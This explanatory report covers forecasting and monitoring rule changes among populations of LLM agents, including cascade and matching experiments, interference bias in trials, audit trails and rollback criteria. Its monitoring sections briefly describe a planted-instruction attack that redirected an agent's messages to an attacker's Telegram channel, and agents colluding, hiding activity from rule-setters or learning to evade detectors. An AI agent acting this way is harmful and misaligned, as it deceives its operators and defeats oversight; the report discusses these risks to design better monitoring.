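The Nasdaq team had to program its agents or train them in the simulation. An LLM agent can read a description of a new rule and respond immediately, which makes such simulations much easier to build. A simulation of a platform full of LLM agents can use the same models, so it is something like a trial run of the rule. If the LLM agents stand in for people or older trading programs, somebody has to check that they behave similarly.

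*When Machines Meet Each Other* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether LLM agents could anticipate a cascade. The game resembles six people deciding whether to attend a conference. They value the trip itself at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and each other attendee adds 0.5. Attending costs 4.4. The person who values the trip at 6 will go even alone. With one person going, the trip is worth 5.5 to the second. With two going, it is worth 5 to the third, and with three going, it is worth 4.5 to the fourth, so they all go. The fifth person would get only 4 and stays home. In equilibrium, everyone expects four people to attend and four do.

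The experiment used 50 GPT-5 agents with values from 0 to 49. If each participant raises the value for everyone by β, increasing the price by 1 makes one agent leave directly and 1/(1 − β) agents leave in total, the same multiplier as in the formula for cascades. The total is about 1.3 agents at β = 0.25 and 4 at β = 0.75.

When the agents had no record of earlier rounds, their attendance forecasts had a typical error of 6.7 participants at β = 0.25 and 14.0 at β = 0.75. They expected too few participants at low prices and too many at high ones, as if they had followed only part of the chain. Some of this pattern was unavoidable, because the lowest price should attract all 50 agents and the highest none, so errors at those prices could go in only one direction.

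A record of past rounds reduced the error, especially when prices had moved steadily up or down. For these steady trends, the longest record brought the typical error down to between 2 and 3 participants at β = 0.25 and about 5 at β = 0.75. When prices had moved back and forth, the errors were roughly two to three times as large. A platform that keeps reversing its prices may therefore make its agents worse at anticipating each other and harder to forecast.

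These errors measure the distance from an economic theory's predictions. People may also miss the equilibrium, so the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-5 agents would be good substitutes for them.

Results fit theory better in matching markets. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, central matching rules generally produced more stable and efficient results than free negotiation among agents. A match is stable if no two participants would both prefer each other to their current partners. The agents also reported their preferences truthfully much more often than people did under comparable rules.

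This helps with forecasting a market of LLM agents, but it is a reason for caution when using them to forecast people. A school admissions system might work well in simulation because the agents are unusually truthful, then work less well with real families. Theory was also less reliable for comparing rules. One strategy-proof rule did not always produce more truth-telling than a rule that sometimes rewards misreporting, so strategy-proofness can't fully explain the agents' honesty.

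### Incentives that work all at once

Many forecasts assume that a slightly larger incentive will produce a slightly larger response. Qian (2026) tested this assumption in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, publicly recording the predictions before the experiments. Twenty Claude Opus 4.8 agents repeatedly chose among 16 positions numbered from 0 to 15. Agents earned a bonus at position 0, which represented what the rule-setter wanted. A competing reward peaked at position 12. Agents also earned a little for choosing the same position as their neighbors.

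The table shows the agents' average distance from position 0, over eight runs of each combination.

| Bonus at position 0 | Highest competing reward: 3.0 | 8.4 | 24.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.2 | 11.9 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 0 | 10.6 | 11.9 |
| 18 | 0 | 0 | 10.6 |

When the bonus was larger than the highest competing reward, every agent settled on position 0 in every run. Otherwise, most groups settled at or near position 12. The runs were meant to test a smooth theory that applies only if the agents stay spread out. The agents bunched together in all 72 runs, so Qian considers the theory untested rather than disproved.

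The sudden change can be explained without coupling. The agents shared a model and faced the same payments, so it isn't surprising that they all preferred the larger payment. On a real platform, agents have different costs and goals, so they would probably switch at different points and the total response would be smoother.

The average of 10.6 in the middle of the table is misleading because seven of the eight groups finished between 10 and 14.6, while one finished at 0.3, almost exactly where the rule-setter wanted it. Small random differences early in a run may have decided where each group gathered, and the reward for staying with neighbors may then have kept it there. A useful forecast for this case would give the chance of each outcome instead of an average.

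Qian also tried changing each incentive from this starting point. Raising the bonus from 6 to 6.5 did not help, but lowering the competing reward by 0.5 for each position moved all eight groups to position 0. The comparison is uneven because the second change cut the highest competing reward by 6, from 8.4 to 2.4, while the bonus rose by only 0.5. Raising the bonus by 6 would also have made position 0 the higher-reward choice.

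Qian also found no smooth response in two earlier experiments with a much smaller model. In one, random variation hid any effect, and in the other, the agents scattered as if they could not understand the payments. Only the Claude groups showed the sudden switch, and other companies' models might respond differently.

Theory predicted the results better in another part of Qian's study, where agents with different clues bet against each other in a shared pool. As predicted, the agent with the most reliable clue finished with at least 99.9 percent of the money in all five runs. Two agents with identical clues should also have finished equally rich, but they did so in only two of the four runs that could be scored. They often bet everything, so one unlucky difference between their bets could permanently ruin one of them.

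### A new model can change the best rule

Suppose a platform tests several rules on every available model and correctly identifies the best one. Once a company releases another model, the platform's forecast may be out of date, even if the new model never becomes popular.

*Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) first described this problem in January. In its main example, Alice and Bob each choose a language model to bargain for them, and a regulator chooses the bargaining rules that give the fairest result. Fairness is 1 when Alice and Bob split the gains equally.

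| Models available | Rules | Fairness | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to D | Original | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| A to E | Original | 0.976 | – | – |
| A to E | New | 0.990 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

If the original rules stayed in place after Alice released model E, she would use it and fairness would fall to 0.976. The regulator therefore switches to rules that keep fairness at 0.990. The new rules favor Alice, so she gains from releasing E even though neither player uses it. Shapira and colleagues call this the *Poisoned Apple* effect.

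Researchers used records of 80,100 simulated games between 13 models to estimate how often releasing a new model changes which rules are best. They took every set of at least two models, added one more, and calculated which rules a regulator would then prefer. The old rules were no longer the best after 43 to 53 percent of these releases, depending on the type of game and the regulator's goal. Of the cases where one player gained and the other lost, up to about three in ten were Poisoned Apples.

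In bargaining games with a regulator that wanted fairness, letting it ban one model raised the Poisoned Apple rate from 25.0 to 40.6 percent. The regulator had more combinations of rules and bans to choose from, so releasing a model could change its choice in more ways. The rate fell once the regulator could ban many models.

These figures probably overstate how often a real rule-setter would need to act. They count the old rules as no longer the best even when they are only slightly worse, and in the example, keeping them would have lowered fairness by just 0.014 points. Each estimated payoff is also based on only about 17 games on average, so some changes in the best rule may be due to chance. The models are old, and nobody has observed the effect in a real market.

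A forecast should probably still state which models it assumes are available. Chen recommended repeating tests when the agents' own model changes, and the Poisoned Apple is a reason to repeat them even when agents only gain the option of switching to a new one. Choosing a rule that scores well with many sets of models would also help, even if another rule scores slightly better with the current set.

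### What each kind of forecast needs

A forecast of *direction* is a prediction of whether prices, posts or failures will rise or fall. To validate a forecasting method, forecasters need to test it on several separate rule changes, including some that had no effect or the opposite of the intended one. They should record each prediction beforehand and compare it with a simple guess, such as "the same as last time." One plausible model isn't enough, since in the German fuel forecasts a model that let stations adapt still got the direction wrong.

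The size of an effect depends on both the direct response and the coupling, so matching past averages is not enough to predict it. A randomized trial like the Tick Size Pilot gives a measured effect to compare with the simulated one. If agents influence each other strongly, the trial should also vary the share of agents under the rule, as the road experiment did. Forecasters should give 90 percent ranges, and across many forecasts about nine in ten results should fall within them. Ranges as wide as 15 to 600 percent could pass that test and still be of little use.

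*Timing* is easy to overlook because a round in a simulation doesn't correspond to a set number of days. To check it, researchers should change the rule partway through a simulation and compare the whole path that follows with dated records of earlier changes, such as records showing that some advertising prices took months to settle after the auctions changed format.

Forecasting *instability* means estimating the chance that a population will swing widely, collapse or settle in a very different state. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), the original study of the simulated town where some populations died out, found differences between its five towns within a week. The study suggests that early signs could predict long-term outcomes, but it ran only one town for each model or mixture, so its results can't show whether an early sign was a reliable warning or a coincidence.

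Detecting rare failures takes many more runs. If none of eight runs fails, the true chance of failure could still be as high as about 31 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Ruling out a 1 percent chance at the same confidence level takes 299 runs without a failure. The result applies only to the models, starting conditions and rules in the simulation, so researchers should vary these too, especially near any point where the outcome suddenly changes. They can then test the predicted tipping point in a small, closed group of real agents, where a collapse would do little harm.

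## Monitoring a rule change once it is in force

After forecasting the effect of a new rule, a platform still has to measure its effect on real agents. The usual method is to apply the rule to a random half of the agents and compare the two halves. This works badly when agents influence one another, because the rule also changes the behavior of the agents it doesn't cover.

### How an ordinary trial misleads

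Suppose 100 agents share a server and each makes 10 requests an hour. A trial caps 50 of them at 6 requests an hour. This frees capacity, and the other 50 agents use some of it.

| Agents capped | Requests per capped agent | Requests per uncapped agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 6 | 12 | 900 |
| 100 | 6 | – | 600 |

Capping every agent would remove 400 requests, because each agent would go from 10 to 6. In the trial, capped agents make 6 fewer requests than uncapped ones, and applying that difference to every agent gives an overestimate of 600. Using the total instead gives an underestimate of 200, because it fell by only 100 with half the agents capped.

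The rule-setter needs to know the difference in outcomes between applying the rule to everyone and applying it to no one. *Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference in Online Marketplace Experiments* (2020) calls this the total average treatment effect, which here is −4. An ordinary trial measures it correctly only if no agent's response depends on which other agents got the rule.

If agents imitate each other, the trial understates the effect instead. On the platform that charges for posts, the direct effect is −10 and β = 0.6. When the platform charges half the agents, those agents post 17.5 fewer times a day, and the others follow the average down and post 7.5 fewer. The trial shows a difference of 10 between the two groups, but charging everyone would cut each agent's posting by 25 a day.

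Airbnb measured interference bias by raising guests' fees on some listings and not on others. Interference made up at least 32.6 percent of one estimated effect, according to *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020). *Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation* (2021) notes that other marketplace studies have found a bias as large as the effect itself. These results mostly reflect people's choices, so the bias for LLM agents could be larger or smaller.

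### Whole markets, alternating periods and phases

One remedy is to vary the rule across whole markets that interact little with each other. In the example, average requests are 10 in markets that cap nobody, 9 in markets that cap half their agents, and 6 in markets that cap everyone. The platform can then see that the full effect is a drop of 4 requests, and that 3 of those 4 come from capping the second half of the agents.

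Comparing whole markets makes the trial less precise, because agents in the same market tend to do well or badly at the same time. Suppose 20 markets have 500 agents each, and differences between markets account for 5 percent of the variation in requests. The standard formula divides the 10,000 agents by 1 + 499 × 0.05, or about 26, so the trial is only as precise as one with 385 independent agents. The markets may also be connected, because a seller may run one pricing program in all of them, or their agents may compete for the same AI provider's capacity.

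A *switchback* experiment turns the rule on and off for everyone, so it doesn't need separate markets. Its weakness is *carryover*, the effect of one period on the next. If the platform that charges for posts has β = 0.9, the charge would eventually cut posting by 100. But if the platform switches the charge every 10 rounds, posting never settles, and average posting differs by only 13 between periods with and without the charge. With periods of 50 rounds, leaving out the first 22 rounds of each gives a measured difference of 94.

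*Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) analyzes this practice of discarding early data, called *burn-in*. In the systems it covers, halving the error requires running a standard switchback experiment eight times as long, but one with a suitable burn-in only a little more than four times as long.

Switchbacks also produce less evidence than they seem to. A month of daily switching provides only 30 assignments, even if the agents make millions of requests. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) offers tests for carryover and for *anticipation*, which is agents responding to a switch before it happens. Anticipation could be a serious problem with agents that can read the schedule. If each capped agent saves its 4 blocked requests for the next day, it makes 6 requests on capped days and 14 on free days. The trial then shows a difference of 8 requests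 a day, although the cap has not reduced the total number of requests.

*Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) advises against switchback experiments when carryover is strong, switching is expensive or the system changes quickly. Many populations of LLM agents probably meet at least one of these conditions.

A platform that matches buyers with sellers may be able to keep the ordinary trial and correct its result. *Reducing Marketplace Interference Bias Via Shadow Prices* (Bright, Delarue and Lobel, 2022) proposes comparing the two groups' *shadow prices*. A driver's shadow price is the value that one more such driver would add to the whole system. A driver who only takes rides that other drivers would have served adds little, however much that driver earns. The platform can calculate shadow prices because its own matching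 causes the interference. Calculating them would be much harder where agents choose their own prices and partners.

A phased introduction is the safest remedy for the agents, because the platform can stop before a bad rule reaches everyone. But the early phases have the same bias as an ordinary trial. In the example, the first half of the rollout removes 100 requests and the second half removes 300, so a platform that stopped halfway might abandon a cap that works. Choosing the order of markets at random helps separate the rule's effects from those of other events, but no comparison group remains once the last market joins.

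### What to record

The most basic record should show what each agent did and when, which of its requests the platform refused, and which version of the rule it had received. Moltbook's researchers had no such record, which made some of their before-and-after comparisons unreliable.

The platform also needs to know what each agent saw before it acted, such as a rival's price or another agent's post, to find the links between agents. Prices and queues matter because agents often affect each other through them. *Operational Dosage* (2024) points out that trials of services with limited capacity usually don't report how much capacity they planned or what service people received. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether a rule failed or the queue was too long.

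A simple measure of concentration is the chance that two randomly chosen agents run on the same model. It equals the sum of the squared shares of all the models. Four models with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent give 0.30. If one model grows to 70 percent and the others have 10 percent each, the figure rises to 0.52. The same calculation works for providers. The measure can understate how similarly agents behave, because different models make some of the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time.

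Breaches are easy to undercount if one owner can open several accounts. With a cap of 6 requests per account, an owner with two accounts can make 12. Agents can also move their activity where the rule-setter can't see it. If capped agents send their other 4 requests to a different provider, the cap appears to work. One warning sign is an agent that makes fewer requests but completes as many jobs as before.

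Agents may also move to another channel without their owners' knowledge. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the security firm Zenity Labs planted instructions that made an OpenClaw agent accept an attacker's messages over Telegram. The operator of the agent's original channel would not have seen those messages.

### What the stock market's audit trail can show

The United States has a very detailed record of automated trading, the Consolidated Audit Trail. Exchanges and brokers report when an order originates, when one firm passes it to another, and when someone changes, cancels or executes it. The system links the firms' separate order numbers into a single history, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026).

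An older system that regulators still use covers only completed trades, so it can't reveal spoofing, which depends on canceled orders. Regulators could use the audit trail to follow how each broker's cancellations changed across all exchanges after a new message fee.

But the trail covers shares and stock options, not futures, and the 2010 flash crash began in a futures contract. It also records what traders did but not why, so a program that cancels an order because of news can leave the same record as one that cancels because a rival cancelled.

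The trail took 12 years to complete, from the SEC's 2012 rule to July 2024. The plan approved in 2016 included a forecast of about 14.6 trillion records a year, and the SEC estimated annual costs of about $56 million. By 2024 the system was receiving 154 trillion events a year, and the initial budget for 2025 was more than $248 million.

Much of the SEC's work on the consolidated audit trail in 2025 and 2026 has aimed to make it cheaper and less intrusive. In January 2026 the SEC let the exchanges remove customers' names, addresses and years of birth. An anonymous code can still connect one customer's orders at different brokers, but regulators must ask the brokers who the customer is. Further cuts in March shortened how long the trail keeps data, according to XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026).

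On 20 November the SEC proposed taking over the trail from the exchanges and funding it with money from Congress. Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, reports that the plan would save more than $100 million a year. An industry group that welcomed the plan had called the trail "a honeypot of sensitive investor information." Moving the data to the SEC would not by itself remove that risk, and a recent data lapse at the SEC had already added to privacy concerns.

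A platform for AI agents could save money by keeping full records for just a random 10 percent of them. That may be enough to measure average behavior, but only about 1 percent of pairs would have both agents in the sample, so the records would miss most of the links through which second-order effects spread.

### Alarms and false alarms

Reid and colleagues suggest checking for collusion by looking for prices that move together, bids that reinforce each other, and similar responses from supposedly independent agents. But a shared model or a rise in everyone's costs can produce the same patterns.

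A more informative test is to watch what happens after one seller cuts its price for its own reasons, such as clearing old stock. If its rivals then cut their prices deeply and everyone later returns to the old price, the pattern resembles the punishment that Calvano and colleagues found in their simulations. It could still be an ordinary price war, so investigators should also check whether prices stay well above costs.

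Even a good test produces many false alarms if collusion is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 markets are colluding, and a test catches 90 percent of them but also flags 5 percent of competitive markets. It flags 18 colluding markets and 49 competitive ones, so 73 percent of its alarms are false. If the test is repeated every week and the results are independent, a competitive market has a 93 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. An alarm should therefore lead to an investigation rather than an automatic fine.

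The formula for cascades also suggests that slow recovery from small disturbances is an early sign of instability. The remaining deviation is multiplied by β each round, so it fades slowly when β is just below the tipping point at 1. If random disturbances keep arriving, the variance of the average is proportional to 1/(1 − β²), which rises as β approaches 1.

| β | Rounds for a disturbance to halve | Variance, compared with β = 0 |
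|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.1 times |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 times |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 times |

A platform can estimate β from how closely each round's average follows the previous one. But with 30 rounds of data and a true β of 0.6, the estimate will typically be off by about 0.15. A long news event can also produce a high estimate, even if the agents ignore each other, because it can make the average drift slowly.

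Slow recovery is a useful warning sign when coupling builds up gradually, but not when a new instruction changes every agent's behavior at once, as in the road experiment.

For sudden failures, Reid and colleagues propose automatic limits that slow agents down and then pause them if their combined use of a resource gets too high. They recommend hiding the trigger so that agents can't exploit it. Agents would then be less likely to rush to act just before the limit, but they could still learn the trigger by testing it, and their owners would find it harder to plan. A compromise is to publish what the platform measures and how it will respond, but keep the exact threshold secret.

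### Following agents across organizations

When agents from several organizations interact, each organization can see its own agents but not the pattern they form together. Reid and colleagues call this the *population-scale monitoring gap*. Their proposals for closing it on a shared platform resemble the audit trail:

- Each agent has an identity that links it to a responsible person or organization.
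- Each organization adds a digital signature to the records of its own agents' actions.
- A shared log connects these records and reveals any later tampering.
- Organizations report incidents to each other, and the platform looks for patterns across all of them.

A signed record can still be false, because the signature proves only that the organization stands behind it. Comparing the two sides' records of a transaction would catch some false records, but not those that both sides agreed to falsify.

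A platform can require all this as a condition of entry, much as American regulators require brokers to report their orders. Nobody has that power on the open internet, and Reid and colleagues find that the shared infrastructure this requires does not yet exist. The companies they consulted rarely designed their agents to coordinate with each other, so there is little practical experience to draw on. Darius and colleagues have the same limitation and use scenarios, including trading agents that herd together or tacitly collude in an electricity market. These scenarios can help a monitor decide what to look for, but they can't show how often it happens.

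More complete logs also create risks. An agent's records may contain its owner's private messages, and a seller's records may reveal its pricing strategy. If competing sellers could read each other's logs, the monitoring system might help them collude. Only the monitor should therefore receive the full logs, while participants see their own records and totals released after a delay. Giving the monitor only totals would protect privacy better, but it would make the links between agents impossible to trace.

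Agents may also adapt to whatever the platform measures. If a cap counts requests, an agent can pack several jobs into one request. Reid and colleagues warn against training agents to avoid detection measures such as message monitoring, since this could teach them to collude in less visible ways. They describe telling an agent in some tests that nobody is monitoring it, to see whether its behavior changes. It also helps to track an outcome that carries no penalty, such as what buyers pay. If recorded breaches fall but buyers pay as much as before, the agents may have learned to avoid the detector.

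### Deciding in advance when to reverse a rule

A rule can stay in force for a long time if no one has agreed what would count as failure. In June 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish a 2005 rule that protects the best displayed prices across exchanges. Its chairman said it was "high time" to review the rule's unintended consequences after two decades, according to Mondo Visione's *SEC Proposes Rescission Of Regulation NMS Rules 611 And 610(e)* (2026).

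For the cap on requests, a platform could publish conditions like these before it starts:

- **Benefit:** total requests must fall by at least 30 percent compared with markets that have no cap.
- **Harm:** the average time to finish a job must not rise by more than 10 percent.
- **Timing:** the platform ignores the first week and decides after the fifth.
- **Decision:** a named person ends the cap if either condition fails, unless an independent reviewer finds a fault in the data.
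- **Emergency:** the cap ends immediately if more than a fifth of jobs fail for three days in a row.

The numbers are invented, and a real platform should choose its own from past data. Suppose a measure crosses its emergency limit by chance on 2.3 percent of days. If one bad day is enough to end the rule, there is a 48 percent chance of a false alarm within four weeks. Requiring three bad days in a row cuts this to about 1 in 3,000 if the days are independent. In a coupled population bad days tend to cluster, so the true chance is higher. The platform can check this by counting how often three bad days in a row occurred before the rule existed.

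The waiting time should depend on how quickly the agents settle, so it should be longer when β is close to 1. The emergency condition needs to be separate because serious harm is a good reason to act sooner.

Publishing the conditions can also give agents a reason to trigger them. For example, sellers who dislike a rule may raise prices if they know the rule will end when prices rise by 5 percent. The platform can reduce this risk by basing the conditions on several metrics that a small group of agents can't easily change.

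Finally, ending a rule may not restore the earlier behavior. Agents can keep habits they learned under the rule, as Cahyono's agents did after their reward ended, and one organization can't undo transactions its agents have already completed with another. The platform should save the old settings, tell every agent clearly that the rule has ended, and keep monitoring. If the harm isn't urgent, the platform can first end the rule in a few randomly chosen markets and see whether the earlier behavior returns.
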